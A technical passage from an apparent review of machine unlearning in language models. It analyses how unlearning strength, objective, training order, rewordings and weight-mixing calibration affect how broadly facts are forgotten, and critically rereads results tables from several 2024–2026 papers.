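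The gradient for a rewording should overlap strongly with the gradient for the forget example, because the model has to produce the same fact from much the same information. The gradient for unrelated text should overlap weakly, though this depends on the model. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) measured the cosine similarity of forget and retain gradients (their overlap after scaling both to length 1) and found 0.990 and 0.999 in two image classifiers. At such values, gradient ascent can hardly reduce performance on the forget set without also reducing it on the retain set. The similarity was much lower after grokking, a late phase of training in which a network that had only memorised its examples begins to generalize.

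### The same objective at two strengths

Suppose a forget example has an overlap of 1.0 with itself, 0.4 with a rewording and 0.1 with a text the model should keep (these numbers are invented). Let the push be $\eta T$, and let every answer be one token long. A push of 1 lowers the three log-probabilities by 1.0, 0.4 and 0.1, and a push of 4 lowers them by 4.0, 1.6 and 0.4. The table shows what fraction of its starting probability each answer still has.

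| Text (invented) | Overlap | After a push of 1 | After a push of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact forget text | 1.0 | 37% | 2% |
| Rewording | 0.4 | 67% | 20% |
| Retained text | 0.1 | 90% | 67% |

After weak unlearning, the rewording has lost about half as much probability as the exact text (33 percentage points against 63). After strong unlearning, it has lost about four-fifths as much (80 against 98). The objective seems to generalize better at the higher strength, although the rewording's log-probability falls 0.4 times as much as the exact text's in both cases.

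The log-probability of the rewording always falls four times as far as that of the retained text. An objective whose steps had an overlap of 0.05 with the retained text and the same 0.4 with the rewording would have a ratio of eight at every strength. The approximation therefore doesn't imply that strength explains every gap between objectives, since that would require all objectives to have the same ratio.

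A retain term can improve the ratio with little loss of forgetting, at least when the ratio is measured on the retain examples themselves. Suppose a retain example has an overlap of 1.0 with itself and 0.1 with both the forget example and its rewording. With a retain weight of 0.1, the retain example changes by $-0.1+0.1\times1.0=0$ per unit of push, while the rewording still falls by 0.39. Other text that the model should keep gets less protection. If it overlaps 0.1 with the forget example and 0.3 with the retain example, it still falls by 0.07.

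Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) report a result that fits this pattern in *Unlearning That Lasts*. Their dataset has 100 forget questions about five historical events and 500 retain questions about related events, with 400 of the retain questions used in training and 100 held out. After 60 epochs of gradient difference, the accuracy of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 52.6% to 58.9% on the retain questions used in training but fell from 60.1% to 48.8% on the held-out ones.

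### When direct recall can fall no further

In the invented example, doubling the push from 4 to 8 lowers the exact answer from 2% of its starting probability to 0.03%. A test on the original question would probably not show this change, because the model already answers wrongly at a push of 4. The same doubling lowers the rewording from 20% to 4% and the retained text from 67% to 45%. Two runs that both score zero on the forget questions can therefore differ widely in how broadly they forget and how much damage they do. If the runs used different objectives, an experimenter who matched them on direct forgetting might wrongly attribute the difference to the objectives.

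Singh and colleagues show that testing only the original wording of a question can miss many recoverable facts. They asked each forget question in 15 new wordings, both alone and after three retain questions with their answers, and counted a fact as recoverable if any attempt succeeded. After five epochs of unlearning, this raised the share of recoverable facts by up to 43 points over asking the original question once, with the largest rise for RMU. Narrow forgetting can't explain the whole rise, because more attempts give any model more chances to answer correctly, and the untouched model's score also rose by 31 points.

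Probe scores can also reach their floor. After 200 steps of JensUn, none of the questions could recover any fact, and after 400 steps 1% of the facts were recoverable. Singh and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on the retain set, which covers related events but none of the forgotten facts. The share of recoverable facts rose to 23% in the 200-step model but only to 3% in the 400-step model, so the extra steps had an effect that the questions alone could not detect. In the same test, the extra steps did not help gradient difference (53% both times) and barely helped RMU (24% and 23%).

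### Where the approximation fails

The straight-line approximation holds only near the starting weights. AdamW also rescales each weight's update separately, which replaces the plain dot product with a weighted one that changes during the run.

The approximation fails most clearly when a model collapses. In Zhou and colleagues' ascent runs on Qwen2.5-Math, raising the learning rate by 40% turned moderate damage into near-total collapse, whereas the approximation predicts only about 40% more damage. Part of this jump may come from the scoring, because one wrong step can make a whole solution wrong. But the collapsed model has probably also lost something that nearly every solution needs, and overlaps measured on the original model no longer describe the collapsed one.

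The balance between forget and retain gradients also shifts during a run. Singh and colleagues analyse two losses that train the model to reply "No idea". One is based on the KL divergence, and the other, used by JensUn, is based on the related but bounded Jensen–Shannon divergence. When the model gives the next token of the refusal a probability $q$, the total size of the gradient with respect to the logits is $2(1-q)$ under the KL loss and $q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$ under the Jensen–Shannon loss. At $q=0.001$, these are 2.0 and 0.007. The retain gradient is zero at the start for both losses, because the model still makes its original predictions.

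Singh and colleagues conclude that the KL loss causes large early changes from which the model does not recover. AdamW largely cancels the overall size of a gradient, so the small Jensen–Shannon gradient probably helps by letting the retain term gain influence sooner rather than by making the updates smaller. Two runs can then reach the same level of direct forgetting through different sequences of updates that cause different damage.

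### Varying only the strength

Singh and colleagues' learning-rate search tests the link between strength and breadth directly, because only the learning rate changes within each objective. Every run made 60 passes through the forget questions in their original wording. The second column of percentages gives accuracy on the retain questions used in training.

| Objective | Learning rate | Facts recoverable by any question | Retain questions | MMLU |
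|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | | 76% | 52.6% | 59.6% |
| Gradient difference | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 42% | 60.4% | 59.9% |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0% | 58.9% | 58.4% |
| NPO | 7 × 10⁻⁶ | 11% | 24.8% | 57.8% |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 1% | 14.9% | 57.2% |
| SimNPO | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 29% | 70.2% | 58.0% |
| | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 8% | 55.4% | 46.4% |
| RMU | 10⁻⁵ | 35% | 51.1% | 58.6% |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 19% | 51.8% | 56.6% |
| | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 12% | 46.9% | 49.6% |
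| | 10⁻⁴ | 14% | 41.1% | 44.8% |

For gradient difference, NPO and SimNPO, the higher learning rate led to broader forgetting and lower scores on everything else. The effect is large enough to change the ranking of objectives, since gradient difference forgets the most broadly of any run in the table at 10⁻⁵ and the least broadly at half that rate.

RMU follows the same pattern up to 7 × 10⁻⁵. Beyond that, damage keeps increasing but forgetting does not. This may be because RMU pulls activations towards a fixed target, so once they are near it, a larger step mostly disturbs other things. Singh and colleagues also found that varying the retain weight barely changed RMU's forgetting.

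Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024) reported earlier evidence in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, where they tried to remove everything a model knew about one person. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on TOFU, applied gradient ascent to the 20 questions about one invented author, and tested the model every 5 steps up to 25. As the steps increased, performance fell on the target author, including on a test in which the model had to prefer a reworded true answer to false ones, and it also fell on all the material the model should have kept.

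The model lost more of its knowledge about the other invented authors than of its general knowledge from pre-training. It had learned about those authors in the same fine-tuning as the target, so what it knew about them may have overlapped more with the target. When Ma and colleagues removed knowledge of real celebrities instead, knowledge of other celebrities and other retained knowledge declined together.

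### The order of earlier training

If a model's training history affects the overlaps, the same unlearning run should have different effects on models that learned the same data in different orders. Yu, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*. Retrain equivalence is the ideal that an unlearned model should behave like one trained from scratch without the forget set. They argue that methods that use only forget-set gradients cannot reach this ideal in general, because the outcome depends on the order of earlier training.

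Their proof concerns linear regression. With $k$ forget inputs in the rows of a matrix $X$ and their answers in $y$, gradient ascent on the squared error changes the weights by $\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top(X\theta-y)$ at each step. Take two models that learned the same datasets in opposite orders, and let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between their weights after $t$ steps. The answers cancel when one subtracts the two updates, which leaves

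$$\Delta_t=\left(I+\frac{2\eta}{k}X^\top X\right)^{t}\Delta_0.$$

Yu and colleagues show that the squared difference between the two models' predictions eventually grows at least as fast as $(1+\rho)^{2t}$, for a constant $\rho$ proportional to the learning rate. With $\rho=0.1$, this bound grows by a factor of about 14,000 over 50 steps. Language models need not diverge this fast, because the gradient of a log-probability with respect to the logits is bounded, while the gradient of a squared error grows without limit as the error grows.

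Yu and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters in four stages: general instructions, TOFU, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe requests. They varied whether the refusals came first, second, third or last, and kept the other stages in the same relative order. They then trained each model to unlearn the refusals for one epoch, with identical settings. The table shows their results for Llama-3.2-1B. Forgetting is the fall in the average log-probability of the refusal and 20 rephrasings of it, and damage is the change in the average log-likelihood of the TOFU answers.

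| Position of the refusals | Ascent: forgetting | Ascent: damage | Ratio | NPO: forgetting | NPO: damage | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 1.71 | 4.6 | 1.93 | 0.43 | 4.5 |
| Second | 5.34 | 1.27 | 4.2 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 1.3 |
| Third | 6.35 | 2.92 | 2.2 | 1.22 | 0.82 | 1.5 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.2 |

When the refusals came first, gradient ascent caused about four times as much forgetting as NPO and four times as much damage, which is the result a difference in strength alone would produce. When the refusals came second, gradient ascent caused about three times as much forgetting as NPO for each unit of damage, so a researcher who tested only one of these models would draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

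The order mattered more than the choice between these two objectives. With ascent, the ratio of forgetting to damage was about ten times as high when the refusals came first as when they came last. Forgetting was slowest when the refusals came last for 13 of the 15 combinations of model and objective. Yu and colleagues call this a recency effect, and it persisted when they changed the learning rate.

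They also challenge an explanation they attribute to Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland's work on fine-tuning dynamics, that the course of unlearning depends mainly on how probable the target is at the start. In two of the Llama models, versions with almost identical initial predictions diverged once unlearning began.

In a smaller experiment, Yu and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two phrasings of the same compliant answer, and taught it the three kinds of answer in six different orders. They then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the compliant phrasings. The models began to diverge after epoch 5. By epoch 10, only the targeted phrasing had become less probable in four of the six orders. In the other two, both compliant phrasings had become less probable than the refusal.

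In the four narrow cases, longer unlearning did not spread the forgetting to the other phrasing within the tracked period. This may be because the probabilities of all answers to one question add up to 1, so $\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$. Taking the dot product with the gradient of the targeted answer's log-probability shows that the probability-weighted average of the gradient overlaps, including the targeted answer's overlap with itself, must be zero. Since its overlap with itself is positive, some other answer must have a negative overlap and gain probability. The earlier training determines whether that answer is a paraphrase, a refusal or something else. This constraint does not apply between the original question and a reworded one, so results on reworded answers need not match results on reworded questions.

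### The same facts in another format

A change of format is a harder test of breadth than a change of wording. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies and questions about half of the people. The models learned to answer about 80% of the unseen questions about the other half. Krishnan and colleagues then unlearned one attribute, such as the employer, using only question-answer pairs and a retain term. Afterwards, they also asked the models to complete the biographies.

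In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent pushed accuracy on the targeted questions below 20%, but much of the information survived in the biographies. Accuracy stayed about 20 points higher on biographies that had appeared ten times as often in training, although accuracy on the questions fell similarly for both groups. Matching the two runs on question accuracy would therefore have hidden a large difference in how broadly the forgetting generalized.

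The gap between formats widened as model size increased from 20 to 210 million parameters. Larger models lost more of their ability to answer the targeted questions but kept more of the corresponding biographies. Weaker unlearning is unlikely to explain the retained biographies, since the larger models forgot more of the targeted answers. They may instead use more separate weights for answering questions and completing biographies, but this is a guess because Krishnan and colleagues did not measure gradients.

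The objective also mattered. SimNPO behaved much like gradient ascent, but training on "I don't know" answers never lowered biography accuracy below 98%. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the model memorised the refusal as a new response, because the phrase had never appeared in its earlier training. Learning to refuse a question overlaps very little with forgetting how a biography continues.

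Krishnan and colleagues found the same effect of frequency in OLMo-7B, a model with public training data, using facts such as capital cities and who wrote particular books. At the same utility loss, accuracy on paraphrased questions fell less for frequent facts than for rare ones. Where it did fall for frequent facts, the model still scored above 99% on a true-or-false test of them. Because utility loss was equal, a stronger unlearning run on the rare facts cannot easily explain the result.

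### More passes or more wordings

Researchers can also try to broaden forgetting by adding rewordings to the forget set. Suppose any two different wordings of a fact have an overlap of 0.4, and each wording has an overlap of 1.0 with itself. Training on $n$ wordings averages their gradients, so each unit of push lowers a wording outside the forget set by 0.4, whatever $n$ is. It lowers each wording in the forget set by $(1+0.4(n-1))/n$, which is 1.0 for one wording and 0.5 for six. In this approximation, extra wordings make forgetting on the forget set a better guide to how broadly the model forgets, but they don't broaden forgetting at a given push.

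Singh and colleagues tested this with equal amounts of training. One set of runs made 60 passes through the original questions. The other made 10 passes through the original questions and five rewordings of each, so each fact again appeared 60 times. The tests used different rewordings.

| Objective | Recoverable facts, 60 passes | Recoverable facts, 10 passes with rewordings | Held-out retain questions, 60 passes | Held-out retain questions, 10 passes with rewordings |
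|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 0% | 2% | 48.8% | 46.8% |
| NPO | 3% | 6% | 14.1% | 44.8% |
| SimNPO | 29% | 32% | 45.4% | 50.4% |
| JensUn | 0% | 0% | 50.4% | 56.0% |

Rewordings made almost no difference to breadth, which is consistent with the calculation. However, three of the four objectives were so close to zero that the test could hardly have detected an improvement. Only SimNPO had room to improve, and it did not improve.

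Rewording mainly improved retention, especially for NPO, which kept 30.7 points more accuracy on the held-out questions. Singh and colleagues also reworded the retain set, so its greater variety may explain this. RMU seems to be an exception in that it also forgot more, with 19% of facts recoverable after 60 passes and 12% with rewordings. But these results closely match the runs without rewordings at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 7 × 10⁻⁵ in the learning-rate table, so the difference may come from the learning rate.

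Variety matters more when the forget set leaves out some facts. In practice, nobody has a complete list of what a model knows about a person, so Ma and colleagues had the model write 20 questions and answers about the target author itself. They replaced increasing shares of these with the true training questions, keeping the total at 20. Forgetting of the whole author improved for most objectives while utility stayed about the same, so better coverage broadened forgetting without stronger unlearning.

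Increasing the number of model-written questions from 10 to 40 raised a measure of coverage from 0.21 to 0.41 and improved forgetting, but it also reduced utility for every objective except one based on refusals. Ma and colleagues attribute the loss of utility to the additional unlearning steps. Enlarging the forget set without reducing the number of passes changes both its variety and the strength of unlearning.

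With the 20 model-written questions, the average probability of the author's true answers was 0.04 after gradient ascent and 0.51 after NPO with a retain term. The two methods had almost equal utility scores (0.528 and 0.526), so a difference in strength, as measured by utility loss, does not explain the gap. However, Ma and colleagues report each run at the first peak of its forgetting score, which may favour one objective over the other.

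### How far strength predicts breadth

For a given objective, model and forget set, unlearning strength predicts how broadly the model forgets fairly well, until forgetting reaches a floor or a plateau. Strength is a poor predictor of how broadly the model forgets an individual fact. Peleg and colleagues report identical general-ability scores for the Challenger disaster and the Salem witch trials, which suggests that a single unlearning run covered both topics. After NPO, one group of test questions recovered none of the Challenger facts but 80% of the Salem facts.

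*Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) reports an even narrower case, in which unlearning a single example left its influence on similar examples largely in place. Their scores fell, but not to the level before the model learned them. Partial overlap would produce this result, so stronger unlearning might have lowered the scores further.

*Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs* (2025) found that facts were easier to unlearn when models had learned them from several paraphrases rather than one description. The frequent biographies in Krishnan and colleagues' experiment also appeared in varied wordings, yet they were harder to remove. Repetition may therefore make facts harder to unlearn while variety makes them easier, but testing this would require an experiment that varies the two separately.

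Researchers comparing objectives should therefore start with the same model and forget set for each one before adjusting the objectives' strengths. Even then, the objectives may rank differently on a model that learned the same data in a different order.

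## Comparing objectives at the same utility loss

To compare objectives at the same utility loss, Wang and colleagues unlearn with each objective, then weaken the unlearning until the model keeps a fixed share of its recall on the retained data. They call this procedure "unlearning with control" and compare how much of the forget set the resulting models can still recite.

### Extraction strength

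Write $f(s)$ for the text that a model produces after the prompt $s$ when it always picks the most probable next token. For a question $x$ and an answer $y$ of $|y|$ tokens, extraction strength is

$$\mathrm{ES}(x,y)=1-\frac{1}{|y|}\,\min\{k : f([x,y_{\le k}])=y_{>k}\},$$

where $y_{\le k}$ is the first $k$ tokens of the answer and $y_{>k}$ is the rest. The average over the forget set measures how much the model still remembers, and the average over other questions measures retention.

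The model completes the rest exactly only if it picks the right token at every later position, so the smallest $k$ is the position of the last token it would get wrong when given the correct text up to that point. In a 20-token answer, a single mistake gives a score of 0.1 if it is at token 18 and 0.9 if it is at token 2. If the fact is at token 5, a model that can't produce the fact but gets the rest of the sentence right still scores 0.75. The score reflects phrasing as well as knowledge, which probably explains why Llama-2-7B scored so much lower on reworded answers than on exact ones even before unlearning.

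Wang and colleagues chose extraction strength over four other scores, including perplexity (how unlikely the answer is under the model) and ROUGE-L (the overlap in word sequence between the model's answer and the reference). They attacked unlearned models with jailbreak prompts, decoded answers from the middle layers, briefly retrained the models on the forget set, and put random tokens into the reference answers. They argue that a good score may change under such attacks but should still rank the models in the same order, so they measured the correlation between scores before and after each attack. Extraction strength had the highest correlations under retraining and decoding from the middle layers. The correlations pool two models, three forget sets and four objectives, so they could be high even if the score separates similar runs poorly.

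### Mixing and calibration

To weaken a finished model, Wang and colleagues average its weights $\theta_u$ with the original weights $\theta_0$, which they call model mixing:

$$\theta_a=(1-a)\,\theta_0+a\,\theta_u,\qquad 0\le a\le 1.$$

The mixed model is the original model at $a=0$ and the unlearned one at $a=1$. $a$ is set to the largest value at which the mixed model keeps at least a share $\tau$ of the original model's extraction strength on retained text, with $\tau=0.90$ for Llama-2-7B and 0.95 for Phi-1.5. The evaluation uses 400 questions about invented authors outside the forget set, none of which were used in the unlearning runs.

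Retained recall falls fairly steadily as $a$ rises, so a binary search can find the limit. The search starts at $a=0.5$. If that model retains enough recall, the search moves to 0.75, and if 0.75 loses too much, it moves to 0.625, halving the interval each time. The published algorithm returns the last value tried, even if that value failed the test. This hardly matters after many steps, but Wang and colleagues do not give the number.

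Calibration can weaken a run's unlearning but cannot strengthen it, because $a$ cannot exceed 1. If an objective unlearned very little before calibration, it will still have unlearned very little afterwards.

### How calibration changes the ranking

The table gives extraction strength for Llama-2-7B on TOFU's 5% forget set. Raw scores are for the unlearned models with no further changes, and Wang and colleagues report them for only four of the objectives.

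| Objective | Forget text, raw | Retained text, raw | Forget text, calibrated | Reworded forget text, calibrated | Retained text, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 |
| NPO | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | | | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
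| "I don't know" answers | | | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.48 | 0.78 |

NPO forgot the least of the four objectives on the raw scores. After calibration, it ranks second of six, and gradient ascent falls to last. The mixing that restored the retained text also restored most of the forget text under gradient ascent and about half of it under RMU, so their raw scores of zero were largely a result of unlearning too strongly.

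The KL version of ascent and NPO have almost the same recall on exact text, at 0.095 and 0.110, but NPO leaves nearly twice as much recall on rewordings. Their retained scores agree to two decimal places on both exact and reworded text. They use the same KL retain term, with weights of 10 and 20, so they differ mainly in their forget loss. On its face, this is good evidence that ascent forgets more broadly than NPO at equal utility loss.

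### The gap on rewordings

If the forget loss caused the gap, the gap should reappear on other forget sets and on the other model. Wang and colleagues ran all six combinations.

| Model | Forget set | KL version, exact | NPO, exact | KL version, reworded | NPO, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| | 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| | 10% | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
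| Phi-1.5 | 1% | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| | 5% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| | 10% | 0.49 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.13 |

The two objectives tie on exact text but differ clearly on rewordings in only one row. On Llama's 10% set they differ on exact text and tie on rewordings, and on Phi's 5% set they tie on both. Gradient ascent is even less consistent. On Llama, it leaves the lowest recall on rewordings of all six objectives for the 1% set (0.02) and the highest for the 5% set.

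The choice of retain weight also affects the gap. On Llama's 5% set, the KL version's chosen weight of 10 gives the lowest reworded recall of the eight weights tried. NPO's chosen weight of 20 gives a recall of 0.28, but a weight of 50 would have given 0.21. Using the best weight for each objective reduces the gap from 0.13 to 0.06. The order reverses when comparing median recall over all eight weights, which is 0.30 for NPO and 0.38 for the KL version.

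The KL version's good result also looks partly lucky. Reworded recall is 0.15 at a weight of 10, but 0.39 at 20 and 0.79 at 7. The 0.79 is nearly twice the original model's score and is probably an error.

Gradient difference on Llama's 1% set shows how much the calibrated scores can vary within one objective.

| Retain weight $\lambda$ | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
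| Forget text, exact | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Forget text, reworded | 0.00 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| Retained text, exact | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Retained text, reworded | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

Changing one weight moves reworded recall between 0.00 and 0.39, about as much as changing the objective does (0.02 to 0.35 across the six objectives on the same forget set). The high values at $\lambda=50$ and 100 are unsurprising, because those runs hardly unlearned the exact text either. But a simple effect of strength would not explain the results between weights of 1 and 7, where reworded recall rises from 0.00 to 0.32 and falls back to 0.00 while exact recall stays at 0.10 or below.

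The column for $\lambda=4$ suggests one cause. Almost none of the exact forget text remains, yet recall of reworded retained text is 0.5302, the same as before unlearning. A single mixed model is unlikely to produce both results. Wang and colleagues do not say whether they searched for $a$ separately for reworded text, but the numbers suggest that they did, and that at $\lambda=4$ this search stopped at a much smaller $a$. If so, an objective's exact and reworded scores come from two different mixed models, and dividing one score by the other does not show how broadly a single model forgot.

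Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs with different random seeds, but their learning-rate sweep includes the KL version at the same rate as the main comparison. On Llama's 5% set, exact recall is the same in both tables to four decimal places, but reworded recall is 0.09 in the sweep and 0.15 in the main comparison. On the 1% set, reworded recall is 0.00 in the sweep and 0.09 in the main comparison. The runs may have differed in batch size, or the calibration may have stopped at different points. Whatever the cause, two results for the same objective can differ by 0.06 to 0.09, which is a large part of the 0.13 difference between the KL version and NPO. The choice of questions adds further uncertainty. For a score between 0 and 1, the standard error from this choice can be as high as 0.08 with the 40 questions of the 1% set and 0.035 with the 200 of the 5% set.

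Calibration also makes utility only roughly equal across objectives. After calibration, Llama's recall of retained text ranges from 0.70 to 0.79 over the three forget sets, or 85% to 95% of its original level. On the 5% set, four of the six objectives ended below the 90% limit. Ascent kept 94% of the model's recall on the exact retained text, which met the limit, but only 76% on reworded retained text.

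Finally, Wang and colleagues repeated the 5% comparison with limits of 40%, 60% and 90% and concluded that the ranking on exact recall does not change. Their own results for Llama contradict this conclusion, and they make no such claim for reworded recall.

| Exact forget text after calibration | Keep 40% | Keep 60% | Keep 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent with KL penalty | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Gradient difference | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
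| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
| NPO | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| RMU | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| "I don't know" answers | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Ascent ranks third at the two looser limits and last at 90%. NPO's recall falls from 0.28 to 0.12 as the limit tightens from 60% to 90%, although it should rise, because mixing in more of the original model should bring forgotten text back. The three NPO scores may come from different runs. If the score at 90% had followed the trend of the other two, NPO would have been far behind the KL version on exact text instead of tied with it.

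The large gaps between objectives are more reliable. On the 5% set, ascent's exact recall rises by 0.54 as its retained recall rises from 0.47 to 0.76. At that rate, the 0.07 difference in retained recall between ascent and RMU would account for about 0.13 of the 0.30 gap in their exact recall. Unequal retention alone does not explain why plain ascent does so badly, though the way calibration weakens a run might.

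### A mixed model is not a gentler run

Mixing shrinks the whole change that unlearning made to the weights, while a gentler run would have made a different change. Suppose a run first moves the weights 1 unit in a direction that removes the target knowledge, then 9 units in a direction that only causes damage. Stopping after the first phase gives all of the forgetting and none of the damage, while mixing with $a=0.1$ gives a tenth of the forgetting and 0.9 units of damage. The two methods agree only if every step points the same way. Plain ascent keeps changing the model long after recall has reached zero, so calibration by mixing probably makes it look worse than an early stop would.

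The calibrated scores from the KL version's epoch sweep on the 5% set support this objection.

| Epochs | Forget text, exact | Forget text, reworded | Retained text, exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.72 |

The shorter runs forgot more, and more broadly, while also retaining more. If mixing could undo excess strength, the five-epoch run should have scored about the same as they did. The calibrated score therefore still depends on the run's strength before calibration, a dependence that calibration should remove. The difference in reworded recall between two and five epochs is also slightly larger than that between the KL version and NPO.

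Wang and colleagues considered calibrating by hyperparameters instead but rejected it. They argue that small changes in the settings cause large changes in behaviour, and that even intensive tuning often fails to reach the desired level of retention. Tuning also works differently for each objective and requires a new unlearning run for every attempt, whereas mixing is smooth, applies to any objective and requires only some evaluation. Mixing does save time. In *UnlearningSoup*, one run of gradient difference on Llama-3.2-1B took about 10 minutes, while measuring extraction strength took 0.05 minutes. The evidence that small changes in the settings cause large changes in behaviour is less direct, because the tuning tables contain only calibrated scores, and some of the jumps in them may come from the calibration. These arguments also do not answer the objection, since a smooth and quick adjustment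 can still lead to a model that no gentler run would have produced.

*UnlearningSoup* allows a comparison between mixing and tuning. Its method, EfficientSoup, trains two unlearned models that differ only in their random seed. It searches the line between the original model and the better of the two, and then the line from the best point found to the other unlearned model. The search minimizes

$$100\sqrt{\mathrm{ES}_{\text{forget}}^2+(1-\mathrm{ES}_{\text{retain}})^2},$$

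the distance from a perfect result with no forget recall and full retained recall. Six to eight mixtures suffice, so the whole procedure takes about 70% less computing time than seven tuning runs.

The table compares the best of seven tuned runs with the best mixture for Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU's 10% set. The score combines four measures of forgetting with two of retention. The original model, which has forgotten nothing, scores 5.57. Weighted ascent lowers each token's probability less strongly as that token becomes less probable, and BS-T also lowers the probability of alternative tokens to which the model gives high probability.

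| Objective | Best of seven tuned runs | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 5.64 | 7.78 |
| NPO | 6.19 | 7.29 |
| SimNPO | 7.11 | 7.35 |
| Weighted ascent | 8.21 | 8.38 |
| BS-T | 8.39 | 8.45 |

Mixing helped the weak objectives far more than the strong ones. The spread among all seven objectives shrank from 2.8 points to 1.2, and gradient difference rose from last place to fourth, ahead of NPO and SimNPO. Much of the difference between tuned runs therefore came from how each run had balanced forgetting against retention, but BS-T remained in first place here and on the five other models tested.

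For gradient difference, mixing gave a better result than any of the seven tuned runs, so calibrating by mixing is not equivalent to using a gentler run. A ranking made after mixing therefore reflects the effects of both the objectives and the mixing. It is useful to someone who will mix the weights in practice, but it may mislead someone who will use the unlearned model as it is. EfficientSoup also draws on a second unlearned model, so its gains overstate what mixing with the original model alone would achieve.

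The theory in *UnlearningSoup* suggests when mixing works. It approximates the squared distance from a perfect result as a quadratic function of the weights. Suppose two models exceed the minimum of this function by the same amount, and let $\rho$ be the cosine between their errors (their displacements from the minimum), measured using the function's curvature. The best mixture is then half and half, and it multiplies the excess by $(1+\rho)/2$. Errors at right angles ($\rho=0$) halve the excess, and opposite errors remove it. An original model that has forgotten too little and an unlearned model that has forgotten too much have partly opposite errors, so a mixture can beat both. But the quadratic is only a local approximation, and *UnlearningSoup* notes that it breaks down for collapsed models. The raw ascent and RMU models of Wang and colleagues are collapsed.

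The binary search also has to be fine enough, because a coarse one could by itself change the ranking of calibrated objectives. In *UnlearningSoup*, gradient difference on the same 3B model ended at a distance of 46 from the perfect result with a search depth of 2, 29 with a depth of 3 and 25 with a depth of 4.

### Matching on forgetting and comparing retention

One can also match methods on forgetting and compare what each retains. In *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2026) adjusted the weights of the forget and retain losses to match the forgetting scores as closely as they could, then compared retention. Their models unlearned from passages of text and then answered questions, so the forgetting scores already partly measure how broadly the unlearning generalizes.

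They kept the objectives and changed how the two gradients combine. The usual method adds the forget gradient $g_f$ to the retain gradient $g_r$. PCGrad, a technique from training one model on several tasks, intervenes when the two conflict, meaning that $g_f\cdot g_r<0$. It then removes the conflicting part of the forget gradient,

$$\tilde g_f=g_f-\frac{g_f\cdot g_r}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r,$$

before adding the retain gradient. Their own method, SAGO, decides separately for each weight in the network. It uses the forget gradient where the two gradients have the same sign and the retain gradient where their signs differ, so no weight moves against the retain gradient.

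The table gives results for Zephyr-7B on the biology part of WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. Each cell shows accuracy on WMDP, which should be low, followed by accuracy on MMLU, which should stay high. Before unlearning, the model scored 64.4 on WMDP and 59.8 on MMLU. Random guessing would score about 25 on either test.

| Forget loss (all with a retain term) | Plain sum | PCGrad | SAGO |
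|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 24.7 / 25.1 | 24.5 / 53.0 | 26.0 / 54.1 |
| NPO | 30.5 / 38.2 | 32.9 / 55.4 | 30.0 / 56.0 |
| SimNPO | 26.1 / 26.7 | 28.7 / 56.4 | 28.2 / 57.4 |

The three objectives differ by 13 points on MMLU with the plain sum, but by only 3 with SAGO, at similar levels of forgetting. How the gradients are combined matters much more here than the choice of forget loss.

Matching objectives on forgetting is unreliable when the forgetting score is near its floor. Gradient ascent with the plain sum scores 24.7 on WMDP, where accuracy can fall no further, and its MMLU score has also dropped to chance. A much weaker run might have reached 25 on WMDP and kept most of its MMLU accuracy. Xiao and colleagues adjusted the weights to match the baseline's forgetting, so if the baseline was too strong, some of SAGO's advantage in retention is due to the baseline's needless losses.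 Matching on utility avoids this problem as long as the allowed loss is small, because retention scores are then far from their floor.

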